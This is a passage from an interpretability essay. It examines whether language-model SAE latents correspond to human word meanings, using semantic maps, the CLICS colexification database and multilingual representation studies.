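A connected range is more useful as evidence that a latent is not polysemantic. English speakers can stand *by* a river, stand *by* a tree or walk *by* a tree, but they walk *along* a river when they follow its course. Zwarts analyzes these senses using two distinctions, whether the person is moving and whether the object is more like a line or a point. Standing by a river and walking by a tree differ on both, but the same word covers them because standing by a tree shares one property with each. A labeling model that looked for one property shared by all of a latent's examples could fail on a latent like this, and the map would show how the examples are connected.

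### What a disconnected range means

A latent with a gap in its range might represent a new category, but it might also be polysemantic, the cutoff might be wrong, or the map might lack a sense or a link. Words have gaps too, and linguists have traced many of them to particular causes.

Dutch *mogen*, for example, covers three separate areas on the map of modal verbs that Zwarts discusses. Speakers use it for permission ("I may go"), concessions ("he may be clever, but he isn't nice") and wishes ("may he live a hundred years"). The senses that would connect these areas include the one in "he may be at home", which *mogen* once had but has lost.

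A similar gap can appear in an SAE when a more specific latent takes over the middle of a broader latent's range and the broader one stops firing there. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. Before claiming a new category, researchers should therefore check whether another latent covers the missing sense.

Malchukov collects other examples. In Vafsi, an Iranian language, the fox and the chicken in "the fox carried off the chicken" take the same case. The subject of a verb without an object lies between them on one common map but doesn't take that case, which leaves a gap. The case once marked possessors and recipients, and it spread separately to objects and to agents. The gap disappears on a larger map that includes possessors and recipients. In Khwarshi, a language of Dagestan, one ending marks possessors and some things that people touch, but not several senses that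 lie between them. Speakers seem to have shortened "I painted her leg" to "I painted her" and kept the possessive ending on "her".

Rakhilina and colleagues distinguish four main senses among verbs of falling: dropping from a height, toppling, collapsing and coming loose. On their map, dropping is in the middle and each of the others links only to it. The map rules out only four of the 15 possible combinations of these senses, and no verb in the sample has any of those four.

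Semantic maps have problems at their edges. The main verb of falling in Hindi-Urdu apparently once covered the whole field, as the related verb in Gujarati still does. It now describes the physical falling only of rain and other precipitation, but it has kept many metaphorical senses, which are therefore disconnected from the physical senses they probably came from. One verb can also cover meanings from neighboring fields. In Shughni, an Iranian language, one verb means both "topple" and "turn", and in a dialect of Udmurt, spoken in Russia, one verb means both "flutter in the wind" and "dry". A latent that fired on flags and on drying clothes would look polysemantic to most people until they realized that clothes flutter on a washing line as they dry. Rakhilina and colleagues conclude that the researcher partly chooses where a map ends, so a gap may only mean that the map ended too soon.

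Typologists deal with violations in several ways. They may add the missing senses, as with Vafsi, or explain the gap by the word's history, as with *mogen*. They may also add a link, which makes the map predict less, or drop rare patterns. In their 2022 article, Georgakopoulos and Polis made a map of 65 emotion senses that needed 160 links. When they removed the 67 links with the least support, the map still fitted 95% of the patterns in the data. After a stricter cut, it fitted 89%. Some of the rare patterns were mistakes. For instance, a link between "choose" and "hate" came from pairs of different Bantu words that a database had merged.

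These remedies are reasonable for words, but with latents, researchers could use them to explain away any result. If they add a link to the map whenever a latent has a gap, every latent will eventually pass, so the map has to stay fixed once testing begins.

Real words are a better comparison, but not the words used to draw the map. Zwarts points out that a map drawn strictly from word data can't have exceptions, because its links were added to connect those words. Researchers could instead draw the map from some languages and test it on words from others. If 10% of the new words had gaps and 40% of latents did, latents as a group would differ from words, but that wouldn't show that any particular latent was a new concept.

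How to interpret such a difference depends on why words have connected ranges, which linguists dispute. Haspelmath describes two explanations. The first is that people use the same word for things that seem similar. If so, a latent with a real gap groups things that people don't find similar, which is at least a reason to examine it more closely. The second is that words acquire new senses one step at a time, each from a neighboring sense. Latents don't develop that way, so if this explanation is right, we have less reason to expect their ranges to be connected, and a gap would be weaker evidence of a new concept.

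## What can a database of words with several meanings show?

Researchers could check whether any language has a word with the same range of senses as a latent by looking in the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications (CLICS), which linguists first released in 2014. It combines word lists from more than 2,000 languages and shows which senses share a word in each language.

A language *colexifies* two senses if it has one word form for both. German colexifies "angry" and "evil", because *böse* can mean either. English colexifies a part of the body and a part of a corn plant, because both are called an *ear*. Vietnamese colexifies blue and green, which are both *xanh*.

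Linguists have separate names for these cases. *Böse* is an example of polysemy, where one word has developed several related meanings. *Ear* is an example of homophony, where two different words have come to sound the same. *Xanh* is vague. Its one broad meaning includes blue and green, much as English "blue" includes light and dark blue.

Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, explain why it helps to have one term, colexification, for every case of a word with several meanings. Polysemy and homophony differ in their history, and for many languages nobody knows the history well enough to tell them apart. Linguists who only record colexifications don't have to decide which of the two they have found, so they can collect data from thousands of languages and rely on polysemy being much more common than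 homophony.

This is convenient for linguists but awkward for testing features. Despite its name, a polysemantic feature is more like a homophone than a polysemous word, because the things it responds to are unrelated. According to the CLICS 4 page on the senses "four" and "language", Angami Kohima, a language of northeastern India, has the same form for both. A latent that fired on both would match a real word but would almost certainly still be polysemantic.

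Coincidences like this usually don't recur in many languages. English *sun* and *son* sound alike, but *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that no other Germanic language colexifies the two meanings. Researchers can therefore remove most homophones by requiring a pattern to appear in several languages or families, though some will probably remain. For example, the CLICS 4 page *Concept FOUR* lists 11 links between "four" and "heavy" and nine between "four" and "louse", but only eight between "four" and "three".

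### From word lists to colexifications

Linguists who document a language often begin with a questionnaire of a few hundred basic meanings and collect a word for each. The questionnaires differ, so the CLICS team makes them comparable by linking every item to a sense in Concepticon, a catalog of more than 4,000 senses. Linguists write these senses in capitals, as in TREE. A program then groups the words in each language that have identical phonetic transcriptions and records every pair of senses in a group as a colexification.

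Tjuka and colleagues illustrate this with three senses in four languages:

| Language | FOREST | TREE | WOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | fɔʀɛ, bwɑ | aʀbrə | bwɑ |
| Russian | lʲes | dʲerɪva | dʲerɪva |
| Yukaghir (Siberia) | aːnmonilʲe | saːl | saːl |
| Yaqui (Mexico) | dʒuja | dʒuja | kuta |

Russian and Yukaghir each have a word that means both TREE and WOOD, French has one for FOREST and WOOD, and Yaqui has one for FOREST and TREE. Georgakopoulos and Polis drew a small map from European languages in which WOOD lies between TREE and FOREST. The map would need a direct link between TREE and FOREST to fit the Yaqui word.

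All three pairs appear in this table, but none of the four languages has one word for all three senses. So if a latent covers three or more senses, researchers need to look for a single word that covers them all, not just a word for each pair.

For each language and each colexification, CLICS 4 contains a 1 if the language has it and a 0 if the language has words for both senses but they differ. If the word for either sense is missing, there is no entry. Earlier versions showed only the colexifications that linguists had found, so a user couldn't easily tell a language with two different words from a language with no data.

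In *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, Snee and List (2026) give three reasons why a word might be missing. The language may have no word for the concept, as might happen with mosquitoes high in the Himalayas. The questionnaire may not have included the concept. Or the questionnaire may have included it, but nobody recorded an answer for that language.

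They wrote a program to separate the last two cases and tried it on 20 senses. For Rahung, a language of northeastern India, the questionnaire left out seven of the senses, including HILL, HUNGER and PAIN, and had no recorded answer for a man's older sister. That leaves 12 senses with words, which form 66 of the 190 possible pairs. For the other 124 pairs (65%), the data can't show whether Rahung colexifies the two senses.

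### How large the database is

| Version | Year | Datasets | Language varieties | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLICS 1 | 2014 | 4 | 221 | 1,280 |
| CLICS 2 | 2018 | 15 | 1,220 | 2,487 |
| CLICS 3 | 2020 | 30 | 3,156 | 2,906 |
| CLICS 4 | 2025 | 95 | 3,432 | 1,730 |

The varieties in CLICS 4 include dialects and belong to 2,152 languages in 247 families. (The CLICS 4 website now lists slightly more varieties, 3,447.) The number of senses fell because the team kept only the 1,800 that appeared in the most languages. They then dropped any variety with words for fewer than 180 of these, which left 1,730 senses. In CLICS 3, almost half of the varieties had words for fewer than 250 senses, although 250 was supposed to be the minimum.

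CLICS 4 has 3,986 colexifications that occur in at least three language families. This set depends a good deal on the team's choices. It includes 2,874 colexifications from the corresponding CLICS 3 set and 1,112 new ones, and it leaves out 1,354 of the old ones. A latent could therefore match a colexification in one version that is missing from the next.

In *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) regard version 4 as the final step for now, partly because every setting is an arbitrary decision that may not suit other people's research. They would rather give users the means to compute colexifications themselves. This helps anyone testing features, as long as they choose the settings before they see which latents match.

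### What a match shows

As in the test on a semantic map, researchers would first find out which senses a latent covers. They would then look for a word that covers the same senses.

A latent that covers ARM and HAND resembles the Vietnamese word *tay*, which means both, though an English speaker might label it "arms and hands" and wonder why the model had combined them. Likewise, a latent that covers BLUE and GREEN resembles the Vietnamese word *xanh*. People already have words for both features, so the researcher can stop treating them as candidates for new concepts.

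The database also helps with features that are narrower than an English word, such as a latent for older brothers. Its word lists contain more than 1,200 words for OLDER BROTHER.

A match is unlikely to happen by chance. The 1,730 senses form 1,730 × 1,729 / 2 = 1,495,585 pairs, of which 3,986, or about 0.27%, are colexified in at least three language families. If each of 16,384 latents covered two random senses, about 44 would match, whereas about 3,300 would pass by chance on a chain of six senses.

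As with semantic maps, though, random senses are too easy a comparison, because models and languages both tend to group related senses. A fairer comparison would be with other pairs of senses that are just as closely related. If the senses that a latent groups together shared a word more often than those pairs did, that would be evidence that the model divides up meanings much as words do.

A match is also fairly coarse. The lists show that a Vietnamese speaker would use *tay* for an arm and for a hand, but not where the word stops applying. A latent could match the word on both senses and still differ from it in cases that no questionnaire includes.

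### Broad concepts

Some questionnaires have a single item for ARM OR HAND because their writers know that the languages of the area always use one word for both. CLICS 2 and 3 treated this item as a separate sense from ARM and from HAND, so they did not count the colexification in the languages where linguists were most certain of it. A latent that covers both arm and hand could therefore have looked more unusual than it was.

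The CLICS 4 team listed 85 concepts that needed changing. They entered each word for ARM OR HAND twice, once under ARM and once under HAND. They did the same for BLUE OR GREEN, FOOT OR LEG and many others. These changes account for 107,921 of the 1,445,845 word entries, or about 7%.

The team didn't split about 30 of the 85 concepts, but replaced each with a single, usually more common concept. BRONZE OR COPPER became COPPER, TORCH OR LAMP became LAMP, and LARGE WILD HERBIVORE became DEER. This makes languages easier to compare, but it removes the kind of evidence needed to assess a broad feature, so someone with a latent for bronze and copper should look in the original word lists.

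Splitting can also create colexifications without direct evidence. The team divided THINK into THINK (BELIEVE) and THINK (REFLECT), but they suspect that no widely used questionnaire includes both. They have the same worry about family terms, where a word listed as SISTER now counts as having four senses, because the sister can be older or younger and can be a man's or a woman's. The team marked the copied words, so researchers can check whether a match depends on them.

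### Why a missing pattern is weak evidence

If a latent covers two senses that no language in CLICS 4 colexifies, that is only weak evidence that the latent groups things in a way people don't. More than 99.7% of pairs of senses fall short of the three-family threshold, including nearly all the pairs that a polysemantic latent would be likely to cover.

Nor does finding no cases show that there are none. Suppose a fraction p of language families have a certain colexification, and linguists check n independent families. The chance that they find no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can ask how large p could be before this chance falls below 5%:

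(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The average sense in CLICS 4 has words from 92 language families. With n = 92, p is 3.2%. So if we find no cases in 92 families, we can't rule out that about 3% of families have the colexification, or about eight of the 247 in the database.

| Families with words for both senses | Highest rate that zero cases can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
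| 92 | 3% |
| 247 | 1.2% |

Most pairs will have data from fewer than 92 families, because 92 is the average for one sense and identifying a colexification requires words for both senses. Getting the rate below 1% would take 299 families, more than the database has.

The three-family threshold makes absences even less informative. If 2% of families colexify two senses and linguists check 92 families, the chance of finding at least three cases is only 28%. Most colexifications this rare would be missing from the list of 3,986. Lowering the threshold would let in more homophones like the Angami Kohima word for "four" and "language".

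The data also have large gaps within language families. The average variety in CLICS 4 has 421 words. Even if each word expressed a different sense, they would form only 88,410 pairs of senses, or about 6% of the total. Snee and List note that the data are quite skewed, with reliable overlap across languages for only a few concepts.

A more basic limit is that CLICS can't contain a colexification involving a sense that isn't on its list. An SAE with 16,384 latents has more than nine latents for every sense in CLICS 4. Questionnaires for documenting languages include body parts, relatives and weather, but not misspellings or unclosed brackets in computer code. If a latent responds to something like these, CLICS can't show whether the latent is a new concept.

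The list also has a somewhat European slant. Much of the data comes from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collection of word lists that grew out of a dictionary of Indo-European languages. In *Conceptual relations predict colexification across languages*, Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020) warn that their analysis of the series can't detect colexifications involving concepts that English has no single word for. A researcher would most want to check those concepts, because a labeling model that works in English is likely to have trouble with them.

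### Languages that share a history

The calculation above assumed that the families were independent, but languages within a family clearly aren't. CLICS 3 had 395 Austronesian varieties, 173 Indo-European ones and 35 Uralic ones. If a colexification arose once in an ancestor of the Austronesian languages, hundreds of varieties could have inherited it, so a pattern found in 300 varieties might span fewer families than one found in ten unrelated languages. Counting families instead of languages corrects for most of the effect of inheritance.

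Counting by language family doesn't correct for borrowing between families. Speakers can borrow a word along with both of its senses, or give one of their own words a second sense that their neighbors' word has. Gfeller and colleagues cite a study of European languages which found that, between unrelated languages, colexification patterns (which meanings share a word) are more prone to borrowing than the sounds of words. Ninety-two families might therefore provide only as much evidence as, say, 30 independent ones. Finding no cases would then be consistent with a true rate of almost 10%.

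Gfeller and colleagues used family trees for 156 Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic languages to estimate how often languages gained or lost each colexification, where one word has two senses. Closely related senses shared a word across more of a family tree, and their colexifications changed more slowly. Senses that people mention often, or for which languages tend to borrow words, shared a word less often, and their colexifications changed faster. The three families also differed considerably.

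These results affect how to interpret a rare match. If a colexification changes quickly, languages may have gained and lost it many times without linguists recording it. Its absence from today's word lists is then even weaker evidence that people never grouped those senses together.

### Which senses share a word

If linguists could predict which pairs of senses languages colexify, they could ask whether a missing pair was surprising. Xu and colleagues tested several predictors on 246 languages from 41 families. They tested how well the predictors could distinguish 8,909 pairs of senses that at least two languages colexify from equally large random samples of pairs that at most one language colexifies.

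The best predictors measured how closely two senses were related. One came from an online game in which people respond to a word with the first word that comes to mind. Using these associations, Xu and colleagues classified about 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the errors were colexifications that the associations failed to predict. Word frequency predicted colexification no better than guessing.

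Association also predicted how widespread a colexification was, even when Xu and colleagues controlled for language family, climate or region. The correlation was fairly weak, at less than 0.25. They got similar results when they sampled only one language per family, so the pattern isn't just due to the large number of Indo-European languages in the data.

Some colexified senses are only indirectly associated. "Birch" and "sap", for example, are connected through "tree". Almost all the colexified pairs (99.84%) were at most three associations apart. But three associations can also connect "nettle" to "water", by way of "tree" and "world", so many pairs that no language colexifies are probably that close too.

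Brochhagen and Boleda (*When do languages use the same word for different meanings?*, 2022) found that senses can also be too closely related to be likely to share a word. They used CLICS 3 data on 1,453 senses in 1,259 languages. They measured relatedness by combining word associations with how similar the words' contexts are in Dutch and English text. Their model, which also took into account how often related and nearby languages colexify the same pair, was right 84% of the time on data where half the cases were colexifications.

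Languages were more likely to colexify two senses (use one word for both) the more closely related the senses were, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the likelihood probably fell, though the data are also consistent with it leveling off. Brochhagen and Boleda attribute this to speakers' need to distinguish some closely related senses. For example, it would be hard to give directions if one word meant both "left" and "right".

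Researchers compared 79 pairs of opposites with 70 pairs of parts and wholes, such as toe and foot, and 155 pairs where one sense includes the other, such as cattle and calf. Languages colexified opposites (used one word for both) less often than pairs in either of the other groups. But at least 40 languages have one word for "lend" and "borrow".

A latent can match no word for an ordinary reason: languages often keep meanings separate when confusing them would cause problems. A latent that fires on both Tuesday and Thursday might have no matching word because people need to tell the days apart, even though there is nothing alien about it. Latents aren't used to communicate with listeners, so we should expect some of them to combine opposites and close alternatives that languages keep separate.

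Researchers could use a model like Brochhagen and Boleda's to sort the latents that don't match any word in the database. If two senses seem likely to share a word but no recorded language uses one word for both, the database may just be incomplete. If they seem very unlikely to share a word, the latent could be polysemantic or could reflect a connection people haven't made. The model's predictions can't distinguish between these two explanations, but they would help researchers choose which latents to examine.

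Which meanings are likely to share a word also varies around the world. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) compared emotion terms in 2,474 languages. They built networks that link two emotions if languages use one word for both. These networks differed significantly between language families, and families that were geographically closer had more similar networks. The networks also shared some structure. In *The Meaning of Emotion*, a summary of the study, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History reports that the best predictors of which emotions grouped together were how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

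A latent's grouping of emotions may seem odd in English but be normal in another part of the world. A latent that grouped a calm, pleasant emotion with an agitated, unpleasant one would be more unusual, but it would still need further testing before anyone called it a new concept.

### Words that share a piece

Related senses often have different words that share a part. English *grandfather* and *grandmother*, for example, both contain *grand*, which here means one generation further away. This is called *partial colexification*, and it lets researchers find connections they would miss if they compared only whole words.

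In *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, Rubehn and List (2025) distinguish two forms of partial colexification. In an affix colexification, one whole word appears at the start or end of another. For example, in the Chinese dialect of Guilin, the word for "forest" is the word for "tree" plus another syllable. In an overlap colexification, two words share a piece but neither contains the whole of the other, as with the words for "bark" and "forest" in the dialect of Fuzhou.

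They compared the resulting networks for 1,310 senses in 329 language varieties:

| Kind of link | Senses with at least one link | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Full colexification | 1,246 | 4,008 |
| Affix colexification | 1,308 | 38,215 |
| Overlap colexification | 926 | 12,974 |

The affix network has more than nine times as many links as the full one and leaves out only two senses. To find out whether the extra links were meaningful, Rubehn and List turned each network into vectors, so that senses with similar links had similar vectors, and tested how well the vectors predicted other data. Adding affix links to full ones raised the correlation with people's similarity ratings from 0.64 to 0.72. Adding both affix and overlap links raised accuracy at recognizing historical changes of meaning from 79% to 83%, and at predicting word associations from 71% to 81%. These are the best results for each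 combination of links. Overlap links made the similarity ratings harder to predict, so it is less clear what they measure.

Few languages have one word for both "tree" and "bark" (a full colexification), but many build the word for "bark" from the word for "tree" (an affix colexification). If a latent covered both senses, affix colexifications would show that people in many places have connected them, though the grouping might seem strange to someone who checked only full colexifications.

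A latent might even correspond to part of a word. If a latent fired on grandparents and great-aunts but not on parents and aunts, no single English word would match it, though its meaning would be close to that of *grand* in *grandmother*. It wouldn't be a lexicalized concept in the strict sense, because *grand* with this meaning isn't a word of its own, but it would still be a poor candidate for a concept that people lack.

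Partial colexification also helps with senses that are too closely related to share a whole word. *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must*, an article about a 2026 study of nearly 2,000 languages, describes a compromise between saving effort and avoiding confusion. Related senses are more likely to share a whole word if they rarely come up in the same situations, like "breast" and "suck", and more likely to share only a piece if they often do, like "ankle" and "wrist". Unrelated senses, such as "beard" and "two", usually share nothing.

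With these extra links, a match is weaker evidence. In Rubehn and List's data, a random pair of senses has about a 1 in 214 chance of a full colexification and a 1 in 22 chance of an affix colexification. Short words can also share a piece by accident or because they have the same grammatical ending. The 2026 study counted only patterns that appeared in several families, and its results held under looser and stricter thresholds. How much overlap should count remains an open question. For testing features, it seems best to report full and partial matches separately, since a shared word is much stronger evidence of a shared concept than a shared syllable.

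## Do models arrange concepts the way human vocabularies do?

Semantic maps and colexification data help only once researchers know which sentences make a latent fire. Another approach is to check whether the latent's direction is close to the model's direction for some word, or to a combination of the directions for a few words. This requires a reference lexicon with a vector for each lexicalized concept, taken from the same layer of the same model as the latent.

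Researchers need to check that the lexicon's vectors arrange concepts by meaning before they compare a model's latents with them. If the vectors mostly reflected spelling, or which language a word came from, a latent for an ordinary concept such as rain might match none of them and look like a new concept.

### Making a vector for a word

The simplest method is to give the model a word by itself and average the activations on its tokens. But without context, nothing indicates whether "bark" means the covering of a tree or the sound a dog makes.

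To give each word some context, researchers put it into a fixed carrier sentence, such as "I saw a ___ near the river", and average the activations on that word only. This works well for nouns and badly for verbs, since "I saw a eat near the river" is ungrammatical.

The frame can also affect the result if it is in a different language from the word. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents tied to one language by subtracting each latent's mean activation across nine other languages from its mean in that language. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish latents fired weakly on French and Korean nouns that stood alone, but more strongly when the same nouns ended a Spanish sentence. The French latents fired less on French nouns in Spanish sentences than on French nouns alone. So the model will probably represent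 a Thai word in an English frame as somewhat English, and it seems better to average over several natural sentences in the word's own language.

### Making a vector for a phrase

The lexicon must also include fixed expressions like "black hole". Averaging the vectors of the separate tokens gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. Most language models also process text from left to right, so their activations for "black" can't reflect the "hole" that follows.

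Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid both problems by reading the concept from text that comes after it. Their prompt tells the model to remember a concept and then continues with an unrelated fact, "The capital of France is Paris." They compute the concept's vector from the activations on that fact:

v(C) = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here hₜ(C) is the activation at position t when the concept is C, μₜ is the usual background activation at that position, and the weights αₜ sum to one. Only the concept changes between prompts, so what remains after subtracting the background should reflect the concept.

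To test this, they took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They then checked whether the new vector was closer to the model's own direction for the whole word than to its directions for the other 499 words. This was true for at least 98% of the words in each of five models. Using the first piece or the average of the pieces instead succeeded for at most 67%.

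They also used prompts whose answer depends on an unstated concept. For example, naming the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light requires the concept of a black hole. They replaced the direction for the unstated concept with the direction for a different one. In 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the version of the method, the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's top ten predictions and the original answer dropped out. Random directions did this in less than 2% of trials. The concept directions evidently carry meaning that the models use, though far from perfectly.

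However, Gong and colleagues chose the weights using directions for single words, each of which makes a model more likely to produce its word later. A latent that helps the model process a word's meaning, without making the model more likely to produce the word, might not match those directions.

### Subtracting the language

A model's vector for a Thai word reflects both what the word means and the fact that it is Thai. A simple way to separate the two is to assume that they add up:

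vector = overall mean + concept + language + remainder

Suppose word vectors have two dimensions, with English "water" at (5, 2) and "fire" at (1, 2), and the Thai words for them at (5, 8) and (1, 8). The two words for water are 6 apart, but English "water" and "fire" are only 4 apart, so the vectors group by language. The mean is (3, 2) for the English words and (3, 8) for the Thai words. If we subtract each language's mean from its words, both words for water are at (2, 0) and both words for fire are at (−2, 0).

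Subtracting each language's mean works only if the languages contribute roughly the same concepts. If most of the Hungarian entries were for relatives, subtracting the Hungarian mean would also remove some of what words for relatives have in common.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model can use a concept separately from the language that expresses it. The researchers prompted Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian and, in another prompt, "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the activations at the end of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. Copying a middle layer changed only the language, and the model gave *limone*, Italian for lemon. Copying a later layer changed the concept too, and the model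 gave *libro*, Italian for book.

They also averaged the activations for one concept over several languages and had the model translate the average. Llama 2 7B and six other models translated better from the average than from a single language's activations. If each language had its own separate version of the concept, averaging should have made the translations worse.

Researchers could therefore give "water" a single vector by averaging over languages, but they can't do this for *komorebi* or any other concept that only one language has a word for. Those entries are among the most important for testing novelty.

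### A translation model with 135 languages

Kyle Mathewson carried out the most detailed test of the additive model in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*. He studied NLLB-200, which Meta trained to translate among 200 languages, in a version with 600 million parameters. His concepts were 101 basic meanings from the Swadesh list, which linguists use to compare languages, such as water, night and louse. He used words for them in 135 languages, both alone and in the English frame about the river, and calculated how much of the variation between vectors each part of the model explained:

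| Part | Words alone | Words in the English frame |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

He also divided the average distance between concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept. For words alone, the ratio was 1.15, hardly better than the 1.01 he got by shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean raised it to 2.46, and raised the ratio with the frame from 2.25 to 2.69. The improvement doesn't depend on shared spelling, because the ratio for words alone rose even further, to 2.60, when he compared only languages with different scripts.

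Some concepts have much better vectors than others. On a scale where 1 means that all the words for a concept point the same way, "night" scored 0.91 and "louse" 0.12. Mathewson attributes the lowest scores to ambiguous words, rare words and pronouns, which encode different distinctions in different languages. Nouns outside the basic list, such as "hammer" and "basket", also scored lower than the basic nouns, apparently because the model splits them into more tokens. Most entries in a large lexicon would be less basic than these 101 concepts, so many of their vectors would probably be worse. An ordinary latent for lice could therefore fail to match the lexicon because the entry for "louse" was poor.

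The remainder also has some structure. If a language's word for "man" departs from the additive model in some direction, its word for "woman" tends to depart in a similar direction, while unrelated words show no such pattern. Some of these departures may be real differences in what words mean, which averaging over languages would remove. Typologists study those differences, so a lexicon for testing novelty should keep the vectors for individual languages as well as the averages.

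### Do senses that share a word lie closer together?

Mathewson then compared all 5,050 pairs of the 101 concepts with the 2020 version of CLICS. Languages in at least three families colexify 201 of the pairs, such as bark and skin, and these pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. The 3,258 pairs that no language in the database colexifies had an average similarity of 0.29. The difference is large, at 1.43 times the typical spread within the groups (Cohen's d).

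But across all 5,050 pairs, the rank correlation between similarity and the number of families was only 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The effect size compares the two extreme groups and ignores the 1,591 pairs in between. The rank correlation includes every pair, and 3,258 of them tie at zero families. Another 1,241 pairs have one family each and so rank above the tied pairs, but their average similarity was just 0.30. Even if the 201 widespread pairs were closer together than every other pair, and the rest were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.14.

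So the groups can differ strongly even though the correlation is low. But the low correlation does mean that we can't learn much about rare colexifications from a model's similarities. The one-family pairs may score so low because many of them are homophones. The similarities are also an unreliable guide to individual pairs. If we pick one of the 201 pairs and one of the 3,258 at random, the colexified pair is closer about 75% of the time. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an effect of 1.43 would make that 84%, so a minority of very close pairs probably raises the colexified average.

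Within a semantic category, such as body parts or animals, the correlation was 0.32. About half of these pairs share a word in at least one language, compared with a third of the pairs that cross categories, so fewer of them tie at zero. Comparing within categories also removes the effect of differences between categories.

Several controls made little difference. The effect size was 1.41 when Mathewson used only languages with different words for the two senses, and 1.79 for words without the English frame. For example, English has different words for "tree" and "bark", but the model places them closer together than most pairs, as we'd expect from the languages that use one word for both.

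This could simply be because trees and bark are related. Word associations also predict colexification, and controlling for category and part of speech doesn't remove finer relationships like this one. That hardly matters for a reference lexicon, which only needs related concepts to have similar vectors, but it would matter for a claim that the model had learned something about colexification in particular.

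Researchers could also check whether each concept has roughly the same neighbors in a model's lexicon as in the vectors that Rubehn and List made from colexification networks. Those vectors outperformed ordinary word vectors, which are learned from text, on two of three tasks.

### Color terms

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire basic color words in a partly fixed order. Words for black and white come first, then red, then yellow and green, then blue, then brown, then purple, pink and orange. Gray can appear at various points.

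Mathewson averaged the vectors for each of these 11 colors over the 135 languages and found the direction along which the averages varied most. The order of the colors along that direction closely matched Berlin and Kay's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 when gray was left out and 0.86 when it was included at a middle stage.

This result is striking for a model with no visual input, but it rests on only 11 data points, and the direction accounts for just 23% of the variation among them. The direction might also partly reflect word frequency, since words for the early colors tend to be more common. This seems plausible because controlling for word length, which is related to frequency, reduced the ordinary correlation from 0.89 to 0.70. The rank correlation was also already 0.81 after the first of the model's 12 layers, when it had done little processing of meaning.

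### What a translation model leaves open

NLLB-200 is a favorable case for finding shared structure, because translating among 200 languages is easier if words with the same meaning have similar vectors. Such structure is less useful for models that only predict text, though experiments by Dumas and colleagues suggest that they develop it too.

The structure may also come directly from the training text. People who write about trees often mention bark, so a model that learns from their writing will tend to place the two concepts close together. If so, the agreement between the model and human vocabularies is not evidence that other minds would arrive at our concepts independently.

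A model can arrange human words much as people do and still have other features that match no human concept. The study used only human words, so it couldn't have found such features. The averages for 101 concepts can span at most 100 dimensions, while each vector in NLLB-200 has 1,024, which leaves at least 924 dimensions that could hold other features.

### Do latents work across languages?

Those results concern vectors for whole words, and a single word typically activates many latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They found 540 latents that were specific to one language and 503 that two or more languages shared. Each group makes up roughly one in 4,000 of the latents searched.

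These numbers are small because the search was strict. To count, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A latent for rain fires far too rarely for that. The numbers mostly describe latents for things like common word endings and sentence structure, so we can't use them to estimate how many concepts the languages share.

Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) provides better evidence about meaning. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and recorded which latents were active at the end of each sentence. To compare two texts, he divided the number of latents active for both by the number active for either.

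| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Language, script and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 latents, an overlap of 0.39 means that two texts share about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The English–Russian overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, so a lexicon that combines languages will probably work better for latents in those layers than for latents near the output.

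Individual latents were less dependable. Karne selected latents that fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had labels describing its content. In a late layer, they failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases and 30% of Serbian versions. Selecting for English and Russian probably exaggerates this gap. One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on a sentence about a Polish skier only when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic.

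This is also a problem for semantic maps, where researchers need sentences from several languages. A latent may appear to lack a sense because the model performs poorly in the language of the test sentences. Researchers should check each sense in more than one language before concluding that the latent lacks it.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high overlap Karne found between scripts. When Verma and colleagues rewrote languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, the latents associated with each language mostly changed, with overlap typically below 0.3. Almost none of the new latents were associated with English. But they counted only latents that fire mainly on one language, whereas Karne counted every active latent. Serbian speakers also use both alphabets, while models rarely see Hindi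 in the machine-made spelling that Verma and colleagues used. The two results are compatible if scripts share many latents for meaning and few for identifying the language. Researchers who subtract a language's mean vector from the vectors in its lexicon should therefore calculate a separate mean for each script.

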